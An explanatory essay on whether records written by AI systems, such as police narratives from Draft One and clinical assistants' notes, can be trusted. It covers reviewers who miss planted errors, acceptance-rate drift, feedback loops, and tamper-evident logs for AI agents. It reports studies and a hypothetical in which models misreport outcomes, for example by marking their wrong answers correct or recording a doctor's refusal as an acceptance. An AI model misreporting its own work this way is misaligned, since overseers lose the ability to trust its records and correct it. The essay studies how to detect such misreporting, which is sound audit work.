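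Fenzel knew from the disclosure that the trooper had used AI, but not how. The county's prosecutors tried to help with an email on 10 November, which Grigg obtained and reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026). *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) describes the prosecutors' template, which states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things such as grammar and organisation, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation. The prosecutors admitted they did not yet know what judges would want.

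This wording suits a tool that tidies up what an officer has written. An officer who used Draft One could not safely sign a statement worded this way, because that software composes the narrative and selects which parts of the conversation to include. A standard sentence is also the same in every case, so it doesn't show whether the officer rewrote nine-tenths of the draft or none of it.

Two days after the email, police in Gilbert, Arizona, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance and wrote the report with Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the report described no specific threat. He allowed the lesser charges, but wrote that the evidence carried limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed. Both decisions came from one commissioner at an early stage of a case, and other judges may disagree. Still, the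 decisions show that a disclosure and an officer's acknowledgement may not satisfy a court that wants to know who wrote what.

Police and prosecutors elsewhere are divided over using AI to write reports. In Michigan, Mike Collier, Portage's assistant police chief, told the Daily Press (*Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports*, 2026) that officers now say aloud what they see so the camera records it, and that this makes their reports more accurate. This would be an improvement, since it creates a record during the event that the software didn't write. Ron Wiles, director of the state's association of police chiefs, supported using the tools cautiously and stressed that officers still have to check the text. Kym Worthy, Wayne County's prosecutor, warned police chiefs that AI errors could endanger cases and was preparing a policy. Prosecutors in King County, Washington,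 had gone further by 2025 and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

### Whether a signature repairs the record

If the person who responded reads and signs the record, she might correct the software's errors, because she was there. An experiment with voting machines tested something similar.

In many American polling places, voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot for them to check before a scanner counts it. Security experts worry that a hacked machine could print a different choice. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a realistic polling place and had 241 people vote on real machines that had been modified to put an error on every printout.

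Without prompting, only 40 per cent of participants looked over their printed ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Only about one in six of those who looked reported the error. Significantly more participants checked their ballots, and significantly more reported the error, when they were told to review their ballots or were given a written list of the candidates to vote for. The researchers warned that the improvement might still be too small to protect a close election.

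The participants had made their choices minutes earlier, and a printed ballot is much simpler than a clinical note. But nothing depended on this election, so some people may have noticed the error and not bothered to report it. A doctor has stronger reasons to correct a note about her own patient. We therefore can't use the 6.6 per cent figure to estimate how many errors doctors would catch, but it does show that people can hold an incorrect record of their own recent decision and hand it in.

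Doctors also miss errors in text that AI writes for them. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. The study was small, and a reply to a patient is not a record of a decision, but these reviewers had medical training and knew that they were responsible for what they sent.

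### Reviewers with time and a source

Defenders of human review can reasonably object that these studies tested people who were rushed or relying only on memory. A trained reviewer with enough time and the original recording should do much better.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 dictated medical notes through three stages. The notes had 7.4 errors per 100 words after speech recognition. Professional transcriptionists, who correct the text while listening to the dictation, reduced this to 0.4, removing about 95 per cent of the errors. The doctors then reviewed and signed the notes, which left 0.3. The doctors had few errors left to find, so the study doesn't show that they were worse at checking, but it does show how many errors a trained person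 can correct with the audio.

Dictated notes are easier to record accurately in one respect, because a doctor who dictates a note is trying to say exactly what it should contain. Listening to a recorded consultation can reveal that the note includes an eye test that never happened or leaves out a condition, but it won't settle what the doctor meant by "let's leave that for now".

Having the source in view also doesn't guarantee that an expert will rely on it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Every radiologist had the whole scan on screen. The most experienced group classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Reviewers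 who see an AI's version first may be checking whether it is believable instead of working out the answer themselves.

So the reply is right about what good review can do, but it is unclear how often real reviewers work under those conditions. Arizona's state police require troopers to compare each draft with the camera footage before submitting it. Draft One shows the transcript next to the draft for easy comparison, but the software wrote the draft from that transcript. If speech recognition transcribed the driver's "I didn't" as "I did", the draft and the transcript will match, and only the recording can expose the error. When a department creates a new type of user in Axon's system, those users can by default read transcripts and generate drafts without playing the underlying video or audio.

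Time is also a problem, because departments buy these tools to save it. Axon advertises that Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report. The Daily Press cites a 2024 study from the University of South Carolina that found no effect on writing time, and a 2025 follow-up in which officers and supervisors reported improvements in time and quality. If an officer must listen to a 40-minute recording to check a report that used to take her 30 minutes to write, careful review will take more time than the software saves. She is likely to check only the passages that matter most, or to trust the draft.

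A department can find out roughly which of these happens. EFF notes that Axon's log records when an officer requests a draft, opens a piece of evidence, and signs. A supervisor could take 100 signed reports and count how many times the officer opened the recording between the draft and the signature. Opening it would not prove that the officer listened carefully, but if the recording was opened for only 12 reports, the other 88 signatures would be weak evidence that anyone had compared the report with what was said.

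## Why drift can go unnoticed

A clinic that compares its assistant's notes with recordings in January learns how often the notes misstated doctors' responses that month. The error rate may be different by July because the vendor has updated the model, the doctors have started answering the assistant differently, or the assistant has begun to build new notes from old ones. The manager of the hypothetical clinic can't rely on her monthly acceptance rate to reveal this drift, because the rate is calculated from the same notes.

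### Comparing new figures with a fixed reference

A hospital normally detects drift by checking a model's predictions against data the model didn't produce. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. They then ran it unchanged on patients from 2018 to 2023 and compared its predictions with actual admissions. The model ranked patients by likelihood of admission about as well as before, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the decline in performance came between 2020 and 2022.

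*Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmissions and one for suicidal behaviour. Researchers there compared the number of patients who had each outcome with the number the model predicted, and found a different pattern of drift in each model.

These comparisons work because the model doesn't write the list of admissions. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises hospitals to decide in advance how far performance may fall before they act. The clinic's manager could follow this advice by setting an alarm for a fall of five percentage points. But she would be comparing July's notes with January's, and the assistant wrote both. If doctors reject more of its suggestions while it records more rejections as acceptances, the two changes can cancel out.

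### The acceptance formula

Let *a* be the share of suggestions that doctors really accept, *s* the share of those acceptances that the notes record correctly, and *f* the false-acceptance rate, or the share of rejections recorded as acceptances. The acceptance rate in the manager's report, *r*, is then:

r = s a + f (1 − a)

In January, doctors accept 800 of 1,000 suggestions. The notes correctly record 98 per cent of the acceptances (*s*) and wrongly record 5 per cent of the rejections as acceptances (*f*), so the report shows 784 + 10 = 794 acceptances. By July, doctors accept only 700 of 1,000 suggestions, and *s* is still 98 per cent but *f* has risen to 36 per cent. The report shows 686 + 108 = 794 acceptances again.

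The manager knows *r* but not the other three numbers. Even if she knew that *s* was 98 per cent, a report of 794 would fit any true acceptance rate from 0 to 81 per cent, depending on *f*.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out their solution, which amounts to rearranging the formula:

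a = (r − f) / (s − f)

The calculation needs values for *s* and *f*. It fails if they are equal, because the notes would then be as likely to report an acceptance after a rejection as after a real one, and *r* would contain no information about *a*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade answers, and estimates the two rates from cases that people have labelled.

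The clinic could estimate its own rates this way in January, but the correction assumes that the error rates stay constant, as *From case counts to probability sampling* points out for disease tests. If the manager applied January's rates to July's report, she would get (0.794 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.80 and conclude that nothing had changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against a similar shortcut, in which researchers measure a judging model's error rates once and reuse them for every model it judges. A mismatch distorts the result more when the gap between *s* and *f* is small, and in the clinic that gap shrinks from 93 points in January to 62 in July.

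### How large the recording error must be

The table shows how high *f* would have to rise to keep the report at 794 as true acceptances fell, if *s* stayed at 98 per cent.

| True acceptances per 1,000 | False-acceptance rate needed | False acceptances in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 10 |
| 780 | 13% | 30 |
| 750 | 24% | 59 |
| 700 | 36% | 108 |
| 600 | 52% | 206 |

A rate of 36 per cent would be very high for a system that only has to write down what a doctor said. In the Davis study of real visits, fewer than one draft in ten contained a misreported or misattributed remark, and few of those errors are likely to have turned a refusal into an agreement. To hide the fall, the rate would also have to rise by about the right amount at the right time. If it had stayed at 5 per cent, July's report would have shown 701 acceptances and the manager would have noticed. By default, then,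 she should not expect a ten-point fall to be completely hidden.

Small falls are much easier to hide. *f* has to rise only to 13 per cent to hide a two-point fall, and the match doesn't have to be exact, because chance alone typically moves a month's figure by about 13 acceptances. A large fall can also be partly hidden. If doctors accept 700 suggestions and *f* is 20 per cent, the report shows 746, a fall of 4.8 points instead of ten, which is just too small to set off the manager's five-point alarm.

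Recording errors can also cause a false alarm. If an update makes the assistant less likely to write "agreed", *s* might drop to 90 per cent while the doctors behave as before. The reported figure would fall to 730, and the manager might blame the advice.

### A model update that affects both roles

For *a* and *f* to offset each other month after month, a single cause probably has to change both. The simplest such cause is an update to a model that both gives the advice and writes the notes. If a developer trains the new version to be more decisive, it might suggest drugs earlier than doctors want, so that they refuse more often, and it might also record "let's leave that for now" as a settled plan.

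This example is speculative, but there is evidence that changing models can increase a related kind of error. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked language models to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and measured how often the paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. GPT-5.4-mini changed the level of certainty in 11.1 per cent of sentences, while the larger GPT-5.4 did so in 19 per cent, mostly by making the sentence sound more certain. A clinic that upgraded from the smaller model to the larger one might have ended up with less faithful notes.

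*PRIME 2.0* recommends that hospitals repeat all their original tests whenever someone modifies a model. In the clinic, those tests would have to measure *s* and *f* as well as the quality of the advice. The manager would also need to know that the vendor had changed the model.

### Retraining on past records

Developers may train the next version of an assistant on records that the current version influenced. This can cause problems even if every record is true.

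Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, they trained a model on one period's records to predict deaths in intensive care, then simulated its use in the next period. They assumed that doctors saved some of the patients the model correctly flagged, and changed those patients' outcomes from death to survival. They then retrained the model on the altered records, in which more patients who looked dangerously ill had survived.

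Even when only 5 per cent of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining reduced the model's specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly gave no warning, from 44 to 27 per cent. The model gave false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which covers the published version of the study, reports that the model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining.

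The altered outcomes represented patients who really had survived, but the records did not show that a warning had helped to save them. Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose doctors had acted on a warning, and separately tried leaving those patients out of the data. Neither method fully restored the model's specificity. Both also depend on an accurate record of which warnings doctors acted on, and a false acceptance would make that record wrong.

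In the clinic, each false acceptance could mislead the next assistant in two ways. The new model could take it as an example of good advice and repeat a suggestion that doctors reject, which would lower *a*. It could also take it as an example of how to write a note and record a hesitant refusal as a yes, which would raise *f*. In January, 10 of the 794 recorded acceptances are false. By July, 108 of 794 are, or about one in seven.

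*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of retraining on models that write clinical text. One model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each new version started from the same original model and saw the same real X-rays, but learned only from the previous version's reports. Over four generations, the rate at which it reported "no acute findings" despite a serious condition rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent.

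Some ordinary checks would have missed the decline. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20 per cent while the model omitted more and more real ones. In a separate experiment with eye-clinic notes, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, which would count as greater variety on a standard measure. But much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and use of terms for diagnosing types of glaucoma fell by 78.5 per cent.

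He and colleagues deliberately created a very bad case. The later models learned from no human-written reports, and the models were old or small. Adding more AI-written text didn't prevent the decline, but mixing in real records slowed it. The results are good evidence that retraining can increase omissions, but weak evidence of how quickly this would happen in a clinic where doctors correct most of the notes.

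### Records as memory

An assistant's notes can also influence it without retraining. If it looks up earlier cases before it advises, an incorrect note that a doctor accepted metformin may lead it to suggest metformin again.

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had language models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and store the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. The clinic's 36 per cent is within this range, but recording that a doctor said no is easier than deciding whether an answer is right.

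They also modelled what happens when an agent reuses the answers it has marked as correct. The agent makes more mistakes when more of the answers in its trusted memory are wrong, and some of those mistakes then enter the memory. In a test of writing database queries, the agent's error rate rose by about 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of trusted memories that were wrong.

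If the same relationship held in the clinic, with rejected suggestions in place of wrong answers, the effect would depend heavily on *f*. Starting from 200 rejections a month, the loop would settle at about 205 if *f* were 5 per cent and at about 239 if it were 36 per cent. In this model, accurate notes keep the loop weak. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because database queries are a poor stand-in for medical advice.

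Asadolahi and colleagues point out that rescaling the grades cannot repair the memory, because right and wrong answers that share a grade would still share one afterwards. Checking each answer against outside evidence worked much better, raising the correlation between the grades and the truth from 0.22 to 0.81. The uncorrected memory still helped the agent, which got 54 per cent of the database queries right with it and 52.4 per cent without any memory.

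What the agent stores matters too. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept raw records of their past actions with agents that kept only the lessons they wrote from those records. Across three sets of tasks and three models, the average success rate on new tasks was 53.5 per cent with raw records and 49 per cent with written lessons. It was highest, at 59.9 per cent, when agents kept the raw records, wrote new lessons for a task where useful, and discarded those lessons afterwards. Mistakes can still return in this design, because a bad lesson affects the agent's actions, which then go into the raw record.

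Agreement among an assistant's notes is not proof that they are right. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that admitted a new note only if it agreed with the existing ones. They used agents that kept adding their own conclusions to a store of claims, some of them false. Without the rule, the stores usually ended up either mostly true or mostly false. With it, every model's store became 99.3 per cent false, because the rule rejected true entries that disagreed with the false majority. Adding verified facts helped more when the researchers did it early. The stores were artificial and started with planted falsehoods, so the study doesn't show how often real ones go wrong.

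### Repeated rewriting

Notes can drift even if the model and the doctors stay the same, because the assistant may base each summary on an earlier one. In March, a note might record that the doctor "would consider metformin if the kidney test is normal". The June note, based on March's, might read "considering metformin", and September's might read "plan: metformin". If the clinic calculates its acceptance rate from such notes, *f* could rise simply because the patients' histories get longer.

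Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and then paraphrase their own output, up to five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the sentences sound more certain than the originals after one pass, and 40 per cent after five. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed. For sentences about scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first pass.

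In whole radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of far fewer sentences, only 2 to 5 per cent after one pass, although Belem and colleagues had not validated this measurement as thoroughly. When they instructed the models to preserve certainty in the scientific sentences, increases became about as common as decreases, but the certainty of about 40 per cent of the sentences still changed. Such an instruction might make the clinic's total look more accurate, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, even though many individual notes remained wrong.

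Earlier work found a similar problem with facts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed text through chains of translations and found more distortion in longer chains. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a false claim already in an agent's memory can survive repeated rewrites. This can also happen within a single long session when an assistant's context is compacted.

### How doctors adapt

The doctors may change as well. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

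A new set of participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Once they began seeing them, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3 per cent of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that group. This rose to 61.4 per cent in the last block. Their own judgement had shifted towards the classifier's answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

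In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, so adapting to a good adviser can improve a person's judgment.

If doctors adapted to a biased assistant in this way, *a* could stay at 80 per cent while the advice got worse. The manager wouldn't see a problem even if the notes recorded every response correctly. Doctors might also come to depend more on an assistant that flatters them. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that overly agreeable responses increased users' trust in AI and their dependence on it. That study concerned personal conflicts,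 so it is weaker evidence about doctors.

Adaptation could affect *f* if doctors stop explaining their refusals. "No, her kidneys are too weak" is hard to misread, but a doctor who has used the assistant for six months may just say "mm, later". Glickman and Sharot found that unclear data made their classifier's bias much worse. When they trained it on accurate labels with a three-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced the lean, but when the labels were random apart from the same lean, it called every group of faces "more sad". A recorder trained on hesitant replies might turn a slight tendency to write "accepted" into a strong one, although a language model may not behave like a simple image classifier.

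### Software independence

Election researchers have dealt with a similar problem, because some voting machines both take the votes and keep the only record of them. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a test for such machines. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

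A voting system is software-independent if an "undetected" fault in its software cannot have an "undetectable" effect on the election result. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, explains that complex software will always contain faults that nobody has found, and that proving otherwise is practically impossible. He therefore recommends that officials "verify the election results, not the voting system". A touchscreen machine that stores votes only electronically does not meet the definition, because a recount would use the same stored votes. A scanner that reads paper ballots does, because people can count the paper by hand.

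The clinic's acceptance rate is unreliable if the notes are the only evidence for it. In July, an unnoticed fault raises the false-acceptance rate, and the report still shows 794. If the clinic had an independent record of what doctors said or did, it could discover the difference by checking a sample of consultations.

"Undetectable" here means undetectable from the record alone. The doctors who refused the 108 suggestions knew they had refused, and if they ordered nothing, the pharmacy has no matching prescriptions. A later note may mention that a patient never started the drug. A total of 794 shows none of this. A second source can also limit the harm from distorted records. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), such records raised an AI system's failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in its memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when other records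 or images did. Without outside feedback, the system found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases that distorted records had caused it to fail.

Rivest also discusses electronic poll books, which list the people who have voted. If the list exists only in software, officials have to trust it when they check the number of ballots. The clinic has the same problem when it checks the number of suggestions. If the assistant left 50 rejected suggestions out of the record in January, the report would show 794 acceptances out of 950, or 84 per cent. The appointment system could confirm that there were 1,000 consultations, but the clinic would still need an independent way to tell whether the assistant had made a suggestion in each one.

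A system can be software-independent even if nobody checks it. Rivest says a scanner with paper ballots qualifies even in an election with no audit, because officials could still count the paper, although he thinks they should always audit. A clinic that records every consultation but never plays the recordings would also qualify, and its manager would still believe the figure of 794. An audit requires someone to compare the records. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* quotes a draft voting standard that describes an audit as verifying that records from different processes agree.

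Rivest also assumed that enough voters would check their printed ballots to notice a faulty machine, and suggested more voter education if they didn't. The later experiment with altered ballots casts doubt on that assumption. The clinic should be just as careful about assuming that doctors will notice false acceptances when they sign their notes.

Software independence doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a vote. Rivest gives the example of a machine that displays one candidate's name slightly more brightly but may still record the resulting votes perfectly. Similarly, a recording can show that the notes misstated a doctor's answer, but not that months of working with the assistant had changed what she would say.

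Rivest distinguishes between strong independence, in which officials can correct the result without another election, and a weaker form in which they can only discover that it is wrong. A clinic with recordings of all its consultations could usually work out the correct acceptance rate for July. If it had only a few doctors who remembered refusing more often than the report said, it would know that 794 was suspicious but couldn't replace it. The evidence also has to last. If the clinic deletes its recordings after 30 days, it may find July's false acceptances in early August, but by October it could have nothing left to compare with the notes.

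## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it does not

To check July's acceptance rate in October, the manager of the hypothetical clinic needs notes and recordings that nobody has altered since. A tamper-evident log lets her detect alterations. She can detect even those made by the people who run the log, as long as somebody outside the clinic has kept a little information about it. But the log doesn't show whether an entry was true when the assistant wrote it.

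### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a note can therefore check later whether the note has changed.

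In a hash chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. In a toy version with two-digit hashes, each entry's code is the consultation number followed by 1 for an acceptance or 2 for a rejection, so a rejection in consultation 2 is 22. Starting from zero, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the code and keeps the last two digits as the next hash. The last column shows the hashes if somebody changes the rejection to an acceptance.

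| Consultation | Response | Code | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | Rejected, later changed to accepted | 22, then 21 | 99 | 98 |
| 3 | Accepted | 31 | 24 | 17 |
| 4 | Accepted | 41 | 09 | 60 |

If the culprit changes the entry but not the hashes, anyone who recalculates the second hash will get 98 and find 99 in the log. If he also replaces the 99, the third hash will no longer match, so he has to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end. With two-digit hashes, he could also cancel out the change by adjusting another entry, but SHA-256 makes that infeasible.

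The clinic runs the log, so it can replace all the hashes. A computer can rebuild a chain of 1,000 entries in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. A hash chain therefore gives no protection against its owner until somebody else has kept a hash from it. If an outside auditor wrote down the hash 09 after the fourth consultation and the chain now shows 60 at that point, the mismatch proves that somebody changed an entry.

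### Timestamps and erased keys

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, described a way for outsiders to hold such hashes. They wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. In their scheme, a customer sends the hash of a document to a timestamping service and keeps the document private. The service returns a signed certificate with a serial number, the time and details of the previous customer's certificate. It later tells the customer who the next customer was.

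The service could backdate a document only by fitting it between certificates that other customers already hold, and a sceptic can ask those customers for theirs. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could still prepare a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Publishing a hash where many people will keep it, such as in a newspaper, makes this much harder, because anyone faking an old chain would have to replace the copies in libraries. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and its current hash appeared in the New York Times.

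If the clinic sent its latest hash to a timestamping service every night, it could not later rewrite that day's entries unnoticed. It could still change a 9 a.m. rejection at noon, because that night's timestamp would cover only the altered version.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to detect tampering with old log entries on a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key. The machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. It does the same after every entry. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 will find the key for entry 501, but he can't calculate the earlier keys because the hash function can't be reversed. He can delete old entries but can't forge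 replacements. The trusted computer kept the first key, so it can recalculate all the others and detect the tampering.

This technique, known as forward-secure logging, is a good defence against a later break-in, but it doesn't protect anything written after the intruder arrives. Kelsey repeated the point in a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". The technique also depends on the machine erasing its keys. This makes it a poor defence against the log's owner, because a clinic that planned to cheat from the start could keep a copy of the first key and use it to forge the whole history.

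### Proving that an entry is in the log

A hash chain is also slow to check. To check an old entry against a hash she has kept, the manager would need everything the clinic entered in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into a single hash called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

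Suppose the manager has only the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The clinic sends her the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She then makes four calculations:

1. She hashes entry 3.
2. She combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash of entries 3 and 4.
3. She combines that with the hash of entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash of entries 1 to 4.
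4. She combines that with the hash of entries 5 to 8, which should give the root.

If the result matches her root, the log contains entry 3 exactly as she received it. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may concern other patients. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about twenty.

The manager can also check that a later log extends an earlier one. If she kept the root when the log had four entries and it now has eight, the clinic sends her the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She combines it with her old root, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If she had instead kept the root when the log had six entries, she would need three hashes, covering entries 1 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8. She would combine the first two to check them against her old root, then combine all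 three to check them against the new one.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-structured log built on this principle for cases where nobody trusts the log's owner, even at the start. Crosby and Wallach repeated four million events from 13 servers in their university department 20 times to make a log of 80 million. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, the owner would have to send about 3 kilobytes with their tree, compared with an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, with a hash chain of the same length.

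Using one processor core, the system added 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if other hardware created the digital signatures. The department's servers had produced only about ten a second. Even at the slower rate, the system could log a month of the clinic's suggestions, about 1,000, in less than a second. The test used 2009 hardware and SHA-1, a hash function that researchers have since broken, so a modern log would perform differently. But processing time is clearly not a good reason for a clinic to do without a tamper-evident log.

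A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that an owner who knows nobody will check a particular snapshot of the log can alter the entries it covers without being caught. They suggest that auditors who can't check everything choose snapshots at random, so that an owner who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught.

### Witnesses and split views

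The operator of a log regularly signs a snapshot containing the current root and the number of entries. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that the log looked like this. But a dishonest operator can keep two logs and sign snapshots of both. One might show that a doctor rejected metformin, and the other that she accepted it. If the doctor sees only the first log and the manager only the second, both can get valid proofs, because each log is consistent with its own past. They would discover the deception only by comparing snapshots.

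A witness is an outside party that routinely makes this comparison. It keeps the last snapshot it accepted and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new log extends the old one. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that an operator has only added entries, but detecting different versions of the log takes several witnesses.

The number of signatures readers require affects whether an operator can get conflicting versions of a log accepted. Suppose a log has three witnesses and readers accept any snapshot with one signature. The operator could get one version signed by the first witness and a conflicting version signed by the second, and readers would accept either. If readers require two signatures, the two versions need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would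 refuse.

The witnesses must also be independent of the operator and preferably of one another. The network that Transparency.dev describes consisted of 15 devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team was behind all of them. According to the page, more independent organisations would make the system stronger.

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of public logs. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates issued by certificate authorities. In 2011, intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to public logs. Major browsers now reject certificates without evidence that they were logged.

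These logs also help people find false entries. A website's owner knows which certificates she requested, so she can report any others she finds in her name. The clinic could do something similar by sending each doctor a list of the responses it had logged under her name. The doctor could recognize false entries, but only if she read the list while she still remembered the consultations.

In Certificate Transparency, browsers generally accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate. In newer public logs, according to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, the reader's software checks the proof that an entry has been added, and protection against split views is stronger. The organisation that produces the entries also runs the log in these newer systems, whereas Certificate Transparency keeps the two roles apart. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025)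 describes an experimental design that builds public logging into the certificates themselves. Witnesses make it safer for one organisation to hold both roles, but they protect only against later changes because they don't check what the entries say.

### Logs for AI agents

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes a more general version of Certificate Transparency called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). A company signs a statement, such as the results of a security test on a program, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt.

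The receipt contains a proof that the statement is in the log, and anyone who knows the service's public key can check that proof offline. The standard's sample receipt comes from a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as in the clinic's example. The standard focuses on software supply chains, but the service can log a statement without interpreting it, so the same method could work for a clinical note.

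Several groups have proposed ways to apply SCITT to AI agents in Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which the IETF has not endorsed. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have the company that operates an agent sign the record of each important action, while an independent "Evidence Custodian" keeps the log. Another draft describes AGTP-LOG, in which the platform that runs the log signs the entries. The agent can't forge its own records because it doesn't have the platform's key.

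Other drafts address what goes into the log. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) adds evidence about the computing environment that produced each record, which could help a clinic establish which software wrote a note. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers records of whole conversations with agents, which could preserve a doctor's exact words.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a much shorter record of each action. The record identifies the agent, the action, the level of risk and the rule that applied. It has fields for who approved the action and when, but none for conditions attached to the approval. "Yes, if the kidney test is normal" would be recorded only as a name and a time, and the log would protect that incomplete version from later change.

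A company whose agents produce thousands of private records a day may not want to send each one to an outside service. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) suggests keeping the log on the company's own computers and sending only signed snapshots to witnesses that the company doesn't run. The company declares the longest interval between snapshots, so a witness can notice if one is missing. The interval also determines how long the company has to backdate an entry. If the clinic sent hourly snapshots, it would have about an hour, plus any delay at the witness.

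These designs have had little testing. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) built part of a system for controlling agents and found that its log detected tampering as intended. A full evaluation on a benchmark with live agents has not yet been done. Hashing and signing are well understood, so the greater uncertainty is whether the entries will match what agents did and what people told them.

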